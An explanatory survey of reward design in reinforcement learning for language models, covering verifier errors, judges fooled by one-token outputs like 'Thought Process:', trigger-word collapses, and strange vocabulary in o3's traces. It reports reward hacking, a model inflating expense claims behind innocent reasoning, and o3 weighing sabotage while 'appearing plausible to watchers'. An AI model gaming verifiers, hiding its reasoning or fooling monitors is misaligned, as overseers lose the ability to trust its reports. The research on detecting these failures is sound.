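
Rewarding progress helped the smaller model by about 3 points over ordinary GRPO but did not help the larger one. DAPO did better than both methods without rewarding any steps. This is weak evidence against progress rewards, because Xie and colleagues were testing their own version of a competing method. But it shows that a better training procedure can matter more than a more detailed reward.

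GRPO-VPS should also work poorly when the model has memorized the answer. If the model already gives the correct answer, 117, a probability of 90%, even a perfect derivation can raise that by only 10 percentage points. The method would therefore give little credit for sound reasoning on the problems where miracle steps seem to be most common.

Progress rewards have the opposite problem when a task is so hard that the model never succeeds, as on Prakash and Buvanesh's star-shaped graphs. Even a correct first move then earns no credit.

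## What happens when a verifier accepts wrong answers?

Rewarding the final answer avoids the loopholes of step rewards, but it relies on a verifier that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Why verifiers make mistakes

Programs that compare an answer with an answer key are mostly too strict, because a correct answer can be written differently from the key, as with "1/2" and "0.5". Gupta and Joshi report that when such programs accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they recognize only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they recognize 35 to 58%. Xin gave four of these programs reworded correct answers with exactly the same meaning, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2%. Two configurations of a single program disagreed on about half of the cases.

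A trainer can loosen the rules, but looser rules can let near misses through, as with the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000.

Software tests tend to be too lenient, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

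Language models that act as judges are often lenient too, partly because they respond to style. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some learned verifiers are strict instead. One accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

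A verifier's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. For example, a solution that correctly counts two groups as 67 and 51 but forgets that they overlap still reads well, even though its total of 118 is wrong.

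If the judge accepts nearly every correct solution, the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions falls from about 0.68 to 0.17. By the error formula, the useful part of the reward shrinks to a quarter. This suggests that as a model improves during training, its judge could become worse at telling its correct solutions from its wrong ones. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model as it improved, and Gupta and Joshi treat the idea as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key.

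Without an answer key, judges also reject 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When they wrongly rejected a solution to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time.

### Random errors mostly cost time

Random errors weaken the reward for correct answers without favoring any particular wrong behavior. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. When the rewards were reversed on half of the questions, the model learned nothing, because the reward no longer carried information about correctness.

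Not every model is this robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. In another study, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Errors weaken the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so training settles closer to the starting model, and training for longer may not recover the lost performance.

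### An experiment with deliberate errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compares random verifier errors with errors that a model can learn to trigger. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3 7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and deliberately corrupted the checks. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, with four rollouts per problem. Before training, both models answered roughly 20% of the problems correctly.

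Some of the corrupted verifiers made mistakes at random. Others rejected correct answers containing a certain formatting mark, accepted any number within 10% of the correct one, or accepted any output containing a chosen word. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
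| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors slowed learning, but most of the models ended up close to the accuracy they reached with a correct verifier. When the verifier rejected the formatting mark, the models first learned to avoid it and then improved as usual.

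When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the correct value, learning stalled because almost all rollouts came to earn the same reward. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to be accepted.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then solved the problem more or less as before. With "python", they wrote a program, did not run it, and made up the output. For the sum above, one model reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. Writing code without running it had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the random reward experiments, so whether the habit helps or harms can depend on the model.

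Qwen kept most of its ability to solve the problems in the run that plateaued, but lost nearly all of it in the run that collapsed. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, about the same as the model trained with a correct verifier. The untrained model solved 86.2%, and the model trained with "python" solved 4.0%.

The researchers saw the same pattern when they repeated the main experiment with different random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3.

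### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

The ETH researchers attribute the difference to what usually accompanies the trigger. They measured each trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing it would have under a correct verifier. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than other outputs. They then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing one particular three-word phrase. These four phrases show the range of results.

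| Phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that usually came with correct work led to plateaus. "Reason step by" usually came with poor work and was common from the start, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" also came with poor work but was rarer, and the model stopped using it.

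The phrase died out even though it always earned the full reward, probably because the model got good at solving the problems before the phrase had time to spread. Correct solutions also earned the full reward and seldom contained the phrase, so by then using it would have added little reward. The ruinous phrase was only about twice as common at the start as this harmless one, so a trainer could easily misjudge whether such a phrase will spread.

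The reliability of the trigger also matters. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" outputs only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. When it accepted them 50% of the time, training went almost as well as with a correct verifier. A model that can learn to solve 85% of the problems eventually gets more reward by solving them than by using a trigger that works 80% of the time.

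Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for when accepted errors gain on correct answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and they use the exact average update. They divide outputs into correct answers (C), accepted errors (E) and rejected answers (R). For each group, v is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that group more likely. If the verifier accepts a share a of all outputs, and a share h of those are wrong, the logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers changes at the rate

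a(1 − a) × [(v_E − v_C)·(v_C − v_R) + h‖v_E − v_C‖²].

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with h, so accepted errors help produce more accepted errors. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when accepted errors exaggerate whatever distinguishes correct answers from rejected ones.

A simple model with one feature shows the difference. If the feature is a confident tone that averages 0 in rejected answers, 1 in correct answers and 2 in accepted errors, the first term is (2 − 1)(1 − 0) = 1, so the errors become more common relative to correct answers. If the feature is progress toward the solution, which is 0 for rejected answers, 0.6 for an accepted near miss and 1 for a correct answer, the first term is (0.6 − 1)(1 − 0) = −0.4 and the second is at most 0.16, so correct answers become more common relative to near misses. This continues only while the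 verifier still rejects some outputs. Once it accepts every output, a(1 − a) is zero and learning stops. A lenient verifier that accepts genuine near misses should therefore tend to cause a plateau, while one that responds to style can do worse by making errors more common relative to correct answers.

Rewarding near misses can also cause a collapse if they all err in the same direction. Another ETH experiment compared a verifier that accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers but did more harm, especially to OLMo. It can steadily push the model toward overestimating or underestimating, whereas errors in both directions balance out. Accepting 118 is a one-sided error because counting a pair twice always makes the total too high.

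A model's starting ability also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already get close to the correct sums before this training, and every margin the researchers tried made its accuracy collapse except 0.01%, which led to a plateau. The real checker that accepted 10,001 had the same margin.

### A judge that accepted two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an accidental training collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that could see the correct answers. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and 94% of the outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". On 5,000 new questions, the judge rated about 90% of the model's empty responses as correct.

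Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on questions from five datasets. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%, far less than the 72B version, so larger judges were not always safer.

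One possible reason is that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer, rather than the response, with the answer key. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate for these responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of harder mathematics problems. On a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

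The model's final behavior is reward hacking, but it may have begun by accident. A model that often opens its solutions with the same phrase will sometimes write the phrase and stop, even though nothing has taught it to. When the judge accepts that output, the update makes stopping there more likely. The phrase is a hack in these rollouts because it earns the reward by itself. In a full and correct solution, the judge would accept the answer without the phrase, so the phrase only accompanies the reward, as a superstitious habit does.

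Whether a model finds the trick at all also seems to depend on luck. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Training can make judges reject these tricks. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and trained two judges to reject these fragments. The smaller judge then accepted the ten empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, and agreed with human graders about as often as GPT-4o did. However, they did not use either judge to train another model. In the other experiment, training the judge to reject the tricks it had accepted prevented further collapses, but a new search found other short texts that it accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

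Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the prompts, outputs, rewards and parameters of a training run if it has no other information about which answers are correct. If the verifier accepts both 117 and 118, for example, the training record is the same whether one of them is wrong or both are acceptable. The proof doesn't rule out a monitor that can do the mathematics itself, but such a monitor is in effect a second verifier. Moya and colleagues recommend checking some of the accepted answers for errors and using the results to correct the update.

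Sparse checks of this kind helped in the ETH experiments. When the researchers used the correct verifier on one step in ten, the plateaus mostly became delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required the correct verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

### What strictness costs

Lenient verifiers are more likely to cause collapse, but strict ones fail to reward correct work. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 mathematics answers that a widely used program had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

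These rejections did the most damage early in training. The program marked every rollout wrong for about 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. On the 15% of prompts where only the program rejected every rollout, the model had solved the problem at least once but earned no reward. A verifier that accepted those correct answers would fix this without partial credit.

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that the program rejected. The rechecking made training about 6% slower. The table compares the results for two models with 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues chose the problems in HardVerify-Math because the answers are hard to check automatically.

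| Model and test | Strict program | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three other tests | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three other tests | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain was on answers that are hard to check. Xu and colleagues had also chosen training problems on which the program was known to make mistakes, so these results probably show TinyV at its best. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

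Models can also learn strange habits when a verifier wrongly rejects correct answers. In one of the ETH experiments, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words, which fooled the language detector. Both habits are reward hacking, but the models still learned the arithmetic because the verifier required a correct answer.

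Comparisons of strict and lenient verifiers rarely use exactly the same amount of computation for both. The fairest one comes from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, which corrupted the rewards in two ways. In both, the verifier was 30 percentage points more likely to accept a correct program than a wrong one. The model scored 20.8% without errors, 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs, and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Wrong acceptances therefore did slightly more harm than wrong rejections, even though the errors were random and the model could not exploit them.

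Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a program followed by a judge beat the program alone by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. In the same study, a judge trained for the task did worse when used alone. After about 450 steps, its rewards began to rise without a matching rise in true accuracy. But lenient verifiers don't always cause trouble. In another study, flawed software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, because the model never learned to exploit them.

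If a trainer has to choose, a strict verifier is therefore safer when the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes. Otherwise, it is worth accepting slightly more wrong answers to reduce wrongful rejections.

### Why some models withstand wrong answer keys

The same bad rewards can affect two models very differently. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. On the competition problem, this could reward 118 and reject 117, which is harsher than accepting both, as a lenient verifier would.

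On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the answers replaced with wrong ones, but Llama models got worse at 50%. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing whatever answer earned the reward.

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to how faithful the models' reasoning was, meaning whether the steps supported the answer. They used a language model to judge this for responses throughout training. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers had supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's. Llama's responses were also more varied, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its failure.

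Faithfulness predicted success less clearly in other subjects. Nearly all the models scored high on faithfulness in science, and Llama and Qwen scored similarly on problems about networks and grids. The models differed there in how many different faithful solutions they produced. With so few models, it is also hard to separate the effect of faithfulness from that of other differences, such as how much mathematics was in the pre-training data.

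To test the cause, Rahman and colleagues trained two versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters before reinforcement learning, one on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning and the other on the same problems with only the final solutions. They also tried each version with and without extra pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics.

Full reasoning made the model's answers more faithful. It also let the model improve with only eight training problems, or with its own majority answer as the answer key. When 70% of the answers were wrong, the model improved with full reasoning only if it had also had the extra pre-training. The extra pre-training brought modest gains under these conditions even without full reasoning. Knowing more mathematics may therefore matter at least as much as faithful reasoning for resisting wrong answer keys.

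## Are the strange words models use superstitions?

Some reasoning traces contain words that don't seem to support any answer, right or wrong. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published excerpts from the traces of o3, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. O3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" among ordinary sentences. A few words, including "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", came up constantly. On difficult science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in ordinary web text.

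Several observers have suggested that o3's strange words are superstitions, like the pointless movements Skinner's pigeons repeated while they earned food. If so, the words should not help the model solve the problem or earn the reward.

### Strange text in other models

METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, found similar passages in GPT-5's traces in August 2025. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces one in which stray quotation marks appear where words should be, next to remarks such as "Ear illusions."

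GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, sometimes mixes foreign words into its English reasoning. Apollo found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times GPT-5's share of 0.016%. These figures are from OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The foreign words often made sense in their sentences, but they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

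Meta has seen strange text too. *CWM* (2025), its report on a programming model of the same name, describes gibberish becoming rarer at first because it usually lowers the reward. Later in training, gibberish can increase "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on software engineering tasks. This pattern would make sense if gibberish at first made failure more likely, so that training discouraged it. Once the model succeeds about as often with gibberish as without it, training no longer discourages it, and it can become more common by chance.

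### Superstition and its rivals

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists several possible causes of the strange words, and these can operate together. One is that the words are spandrels, a biologists' term for by-products that have no function of their own. If a model happens to repeat a word after a good step and then solves the problem, GRPO reinforces the repetition along with the step. Biddulph's "vestigial reasoning" extends the idea to text that looks sensible but is no longer used by the model.

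The explanation is incomplete, because the same stumble also happens in failed rollouts, and training does not, on average, reinforce a habit unrelated to reward. A superstition must therefore arise by chance or as a side effect of reinforcing something useful. Chance is most plausible on long, hard tasks, where a few successful rollouts have large advantages.

There are four main rivals:

- **Private language.** The words have acquired new meanings that let the model reason more compactly than it could in English.
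- **Filler.** The words mean nothing, but writing them gives the model more computation before it answers. 1a3orn also suggests that meaningless text could help a model break out of a repetitive line of thought.
- **Drift.** The reward depends only on the answer, so nothing holds the wording in place. The words still carry meaning, but the new wording is no better than the old.
- **Concealment.** The model writes obscurely to hide its reasoning from anyone monitoring it.

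1a3orn predicts that removing the words would hurt performance a lot if they form a private language, and little or not at all if they are spandrels. The table extends this prediction to the other explanations and two more tests.

| Explanation | Delete the words | Replace them with plain English | Replace them with equally long nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superstition | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
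| Private language | Much worse | Worse if the translation loses anything | Much worse |
| Filler | Worse | Little change at equal length | Little change |
| Drift | Worse where the words carry meaning | Little change if the translation is right | Worse where the words carry meaning |
| Concealment | Worse if the answer depends on the hidden content | Worse if the translation misses it | Worse if the answer depends on it |

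A penalty for long traces would also help distinguish these explanations. It should eliminate superstitious words, which use tokens without increasing reward, but favor a compact private language.

### What happens when the words are gone

The most direct evidence suggests that the strange words are not purely superstitions. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that several leading models wrote illegible passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing those passages considerably hurt performance.

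But Jose, commenting on 1a3orn's post as "Jozdien", took the results to support a version of the spandrel hypothesis, in which the words aren't part of the reasoning but the model has come to depend on their presence. Jose also pointed out that a trace without them is unlike the traces the model normally writes, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity. A useful control would be to delete the same number of ordinary words that a reader could do without.

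Blocking a habit during training is a fairer test, because the model can adapt. Meta's developers rejected any rollout containing a rare token that the model had given a probability below about one in a million. This stopped the increase in gibberish, so the habit needed continued reinforcement to spread. When DeepSeek's R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its traces, DeepSeek used a gentler method and added a reward for sticking to one language. The traces became more readable, but performance fell slightly. Mixing languages may have helped a little, or the extra reward may have interfered with the main one.

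*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that inserting irrelevant tokens can improve a model's answers, and that different models benefit from different tokens. The meaning of the tokens therefore can't explain the benefit. Extra computation may not fully explain it either, because inserting tokens also changes the positions of the others. This result complicates the replacement test, since one kind of filler may not be a fair substitute for another.

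Some of o3's repetition is too rigid to be an efficient language. In one set of its traces, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". In another trace, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. A phrase that never varies adds almost no information after its first appearance. It could still be filler, a superstition, or the kind of loop language models fell into long before they were trained to reason.

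Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, offer a more systematic way to test what a trace does. They delete the whole trace, paraphrase it, or replace it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated task. If p is the probability of the model's answer with the original trace and p′ is the probability after deletion or replacement, the score is

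(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

It is zero if the change has no effect and approaches 1 as the answer becomes impossible. The paraphrasing score has the opposite sign.

To check the scores, they trained versions of OLMo 3 with known faults. One version wrote its reasoning in a code, another wrote about an unrelated task, and a third justified an answer already given in the prompt. Each score detected its intended fault, although the signal from paraphrasing weakened later in training.

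The method would need changes before it could settle the question about o3. It tests whole traces, so sound reasoning interrupted by 20 useless repetitions of "disclaim" would look healthy. Researchers would instead have to delete, paraphrase and replace only the strange words. The formula also magnifies small changes when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 95% scores 0.67, while a fall from 50% to 25% scores 0.33.

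One user tried a simpler test on o3 itself, asking for a new sudoku puzzle with some of o3's favorite words, such as "marinade", "disclaim" and "illusions", scattered through the request. o3 ignored them but commented on other words, such as "glitch" and "quantum", when the user scattered those instead. Only its own favorite words seemed to be meaningless to it. But when someone else repeated the test, o3 barely reacted to "glitch" or to near-synonyms of its favorite words, such as "renounce" and "sauce". Users also see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which might omit such reactions. Even a clear result would have shown only how o3 treats these words in a prompt, and they may have a different effect in its reasoning.

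### Sensible reasoning that the model may not need

The loan experiment tests whether a model still uses reasoning that looks relevant. The secret rule was to approve Canadians and reject Americans, and Andy Arditi's trained model followed it almost perfectly when it wrote a reasoning trace. Biddulph considered the reasoning mostly vestigial because the model followed the rule only 18 to 26 percentage points less often without the trace. But each nationality made up about half of the applicants, so guessing would follow the rule about 50% of the time. Without the trace, the model therefore lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing.

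*Do models say what they learn?*, the original report on the experiment, describes another test. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the old trace. If the reasoning in the trace had had no effect, every recommendation should have changed, but about 85% stayed the same.

The trace therefore influenced the decision, even though it never included nationality as a reason. In one example, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern when the applicant was Canadian, but described a high risk of default when an otherwise identical applicant was American.

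The two tests are compatible if the model has two ways to reach its answer: responding directly to the nationality in the prompt, or following the conclusion its reasoning has been building toward. The first still works fairly well without the trace, but when the trace and the prompt disagree, the model usually follows the trace. Biddulph is right that the model can often do without this text, but the text isn't superstitious, because it usually decides the answer.

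Arditi and colleagues also tried other secret rules, such as approving applicants whose income exceeded their expenses. After training, the model tended to cite the relevant attribute more often if citing it had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. The changes were modest but in the direction predicted by the difference in expected reward.

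A reasoning trace can also have no effect on the model's behavior. In another informal experiment, a model filed expense claims. It earned more reward for getting more money and was penalized for openly planning to lie. It learned to inflate the claims while writing innocent-looking reasoning, and it kept inflating them after the experimenter deleted the reasoning. This is a special case, because the penalty discouraged the model from revealing its real method in the trace.

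### When the words mean something

Some of o3's unusual words clearly have a meaning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but it used them more as training went on, increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading it. "Redwood", from the name of an AI safety organization, came to stand for many things related to safety, deception or testing.

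Words like these are not superstitions, because they help the model refer to something. They are consistent with drift or the beginnings of a private language. The stranger words sometimes have a meaning too. In one trace, o3 wrote that something "overshadows user instruction" because the developer's instructions rank higher, so "overshadows" meant roughly "overrides". "Marinade" is harder to interpret. One explanation may not cover all the words, and the same word may have a meaning in some sentences but not in others.

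Sullivan and Koller give a theoretical reason to expect drift. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, π is the model's distribution, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly π predicts text drawn from P. They prove that a strict reward for correct answers sets no upper limit on this drift. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, does set one, because the examples are themselves a fixed distance from human language.

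They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't show that good performance requires strange language, because their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer 117 to the competition problem 60% of the time and 118 otherwise, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning as people but gives 117 as its answer 99% of the time. Its drift is about 1.2. At 99.99% it is about 3.0, and it keeps growing as the model approaches certainty, even though the model uses no strange words. Sullivan and Koller reply that if reasoning that would lead people to a wrong answer leads a model to the right one, its words have changed meaning. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why a model would write "marinade".

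In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced more drift than supervised training when a task required behavior that the starting model could not already show. One small model trained on school mathematics began to confuse the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. When the same starting model was trained several times on the same data, each resulting model had its own way of writing.

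Accidental pairing predicts such differences between runs, which the experiments with random rewards had not tested for. But drift predicts them too, since the reward favors no particular wording. The two explanations differ on whether the words serve a function. When Sullivan and Koller swapped traces, the results suggested that the words do serve one.

### Safety training as a possible cause

Reinforcement learning may not be responsible for o3's most extreme repetition. A researcher who worked on the o3 studies argued in an online discussion that reinforcement learning alone changed the meanings of words but did not produce long runs of "disclaim" and "illusions". According to the researcher, these runs appeared almost entirely after safety training, which included supervised training on the traces themselves.

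If that is right, the repetition is a poor example of superstition, because the model didn't acquire it through accidental reward. But the argument rests on comparing two stages of one model, and safety training changed many things at once. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that even the earlier traces were much harder to read than those of other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because OpenAI has not released o3's parameters and researchers did not find the vocabulary in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

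Later OpenAI models seem to write more readable traces, but these traces can't show whether the habit fades by itself when only the answer is rewarded. In some of the training runs for these models, OpenAI accidentally let the models that assigned rewards see the traces, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic made the same mistake with some of its models. A grader that sees the trace may favor readable text even without being told to.

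### Was o3 hiding something?

*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that o3's traces look as though training had made them illegible to "the watchers". If so, the strange words would be reward hacking, because they would help earn reward by getting bad behavior past a monitor.

The published traces don't fit well with the idea that models use strange words to avoid detection. In one that 1a3orn quotes, o3 considers sabotaging its work and writes in plain English that it wants to "appear plausible to watchers". A model trying to avoid detection should have obscured that sentence above all. Strange words also attract attention, which makes them a poor way to hide anything.

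Ordinary text with a second meaning, called steganography, would hide a model's reasoning better than strange words would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of steganography in GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. But Astra has more control over what it writes in its traces than its predecessor did, and it is less likely to include incriminating information. A model can leave information out without using coded language, so a trace with no strange words may still be incomplete.

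### Common habits that don't predict success

Phrases such as "wait" and "maybe" are much less strange, but they could be spurious habits too. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues tested whether the habits typical of reasoning models go along with correct answers in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026). They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models, some trained to reason at length and some not, and had GPT-4o label nine kinds of behavior. For each behavior, they calculated

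lift = share correct with the behavior − share correct without it.

Three behaviors were much more common in the reasoning models. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times.

| Behavior | Share of traces, reasoning models | Share of traces, other models | Lift in text-only models | Lift within the same question |
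|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting itself | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 points | +26.7 points |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

The comparison within a question matters most, because GRPO also compares rollouts of the same prompt. Expressing uncertainty looks harmful when all questions are pooled, but the difference in success almost vanishes within a question. Models probably express more uncertainty on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. Self-correction, however, is clearly associated with success, so it doesn't look like a spurious habit.

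Expressing uncertainty is therefore the best candidate for a habit that became common without helping. But reinforcement learning may not have made it common. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined two versions of OLMo 3 that had been through supervised training but not yet reinforcement learning. The version trained on long reasoning examples expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the other, so it probably picked up the habit by imitating them.

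Well-calibrated confidence was among the behaviors most strongly associated with correct answers, with a lift of 79.6 points in the text-only models. This figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged whether the model's confidence was justified. These comparisons cannot show what a behavior causes. To test that, researchers would have to add or remove the behavior and let the model continue.

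### Did partial credit play a part?

None of these reports isolates partial credit as the cause of strange words. *CWM* comes closest, because Meta's software engineering tasks, where gibberish was most likely to increase, gave more credit for near misses than its other tasks. A program fix received 1 if it passed every hidden test. A failed fix received 0 if it closely resembled the reference solution and −1 otherwise. Mathematics and competitive programming tasks gave only 1 or −1.

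Partial credit could have reinforced gibberish in failed rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, but one of them contains gibberish and produces a fix that resembles the reference. The average reward is −0.875, so that rollout gets an advantage of 0.875, and the update makes its gibberish more likely. Under a strict reward, all eight would earn −1 and the group would teach the model nothing. (Meta weighted the average by length, which would change the exact numbers.)

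However, the software engineering tasks were also exceptionally long, with up to 128 rounds of actions and 131,000 tokens. A longer rollout gives a model more chances to write gibberish and still succeed, even under a strict reward. Meta's remark is about successful rollouts, which a strict reward would have reinforced too. To separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of length, someone would have to train the same model on the same tasks with and without partial credit and compare how much gibberish each version writes.

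### The goblins

OpenAI did find the cause of another verbal habit. From GPT-5.1 onward, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

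To find out why, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

This part of the story is a case of misdirected reward. If the words themselves raised the score, the model learned what the reward favored rather than an accidental pairing. The comparison doesn't quite prove that the words raised the score, because playful answers may mention goblins more often and also score higher for other reasons. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again.

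The habit then spread to prompts where the Nerdy reward was never applied. As creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit could also spread through supervised training, because OpenAI reused its models' outputs as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

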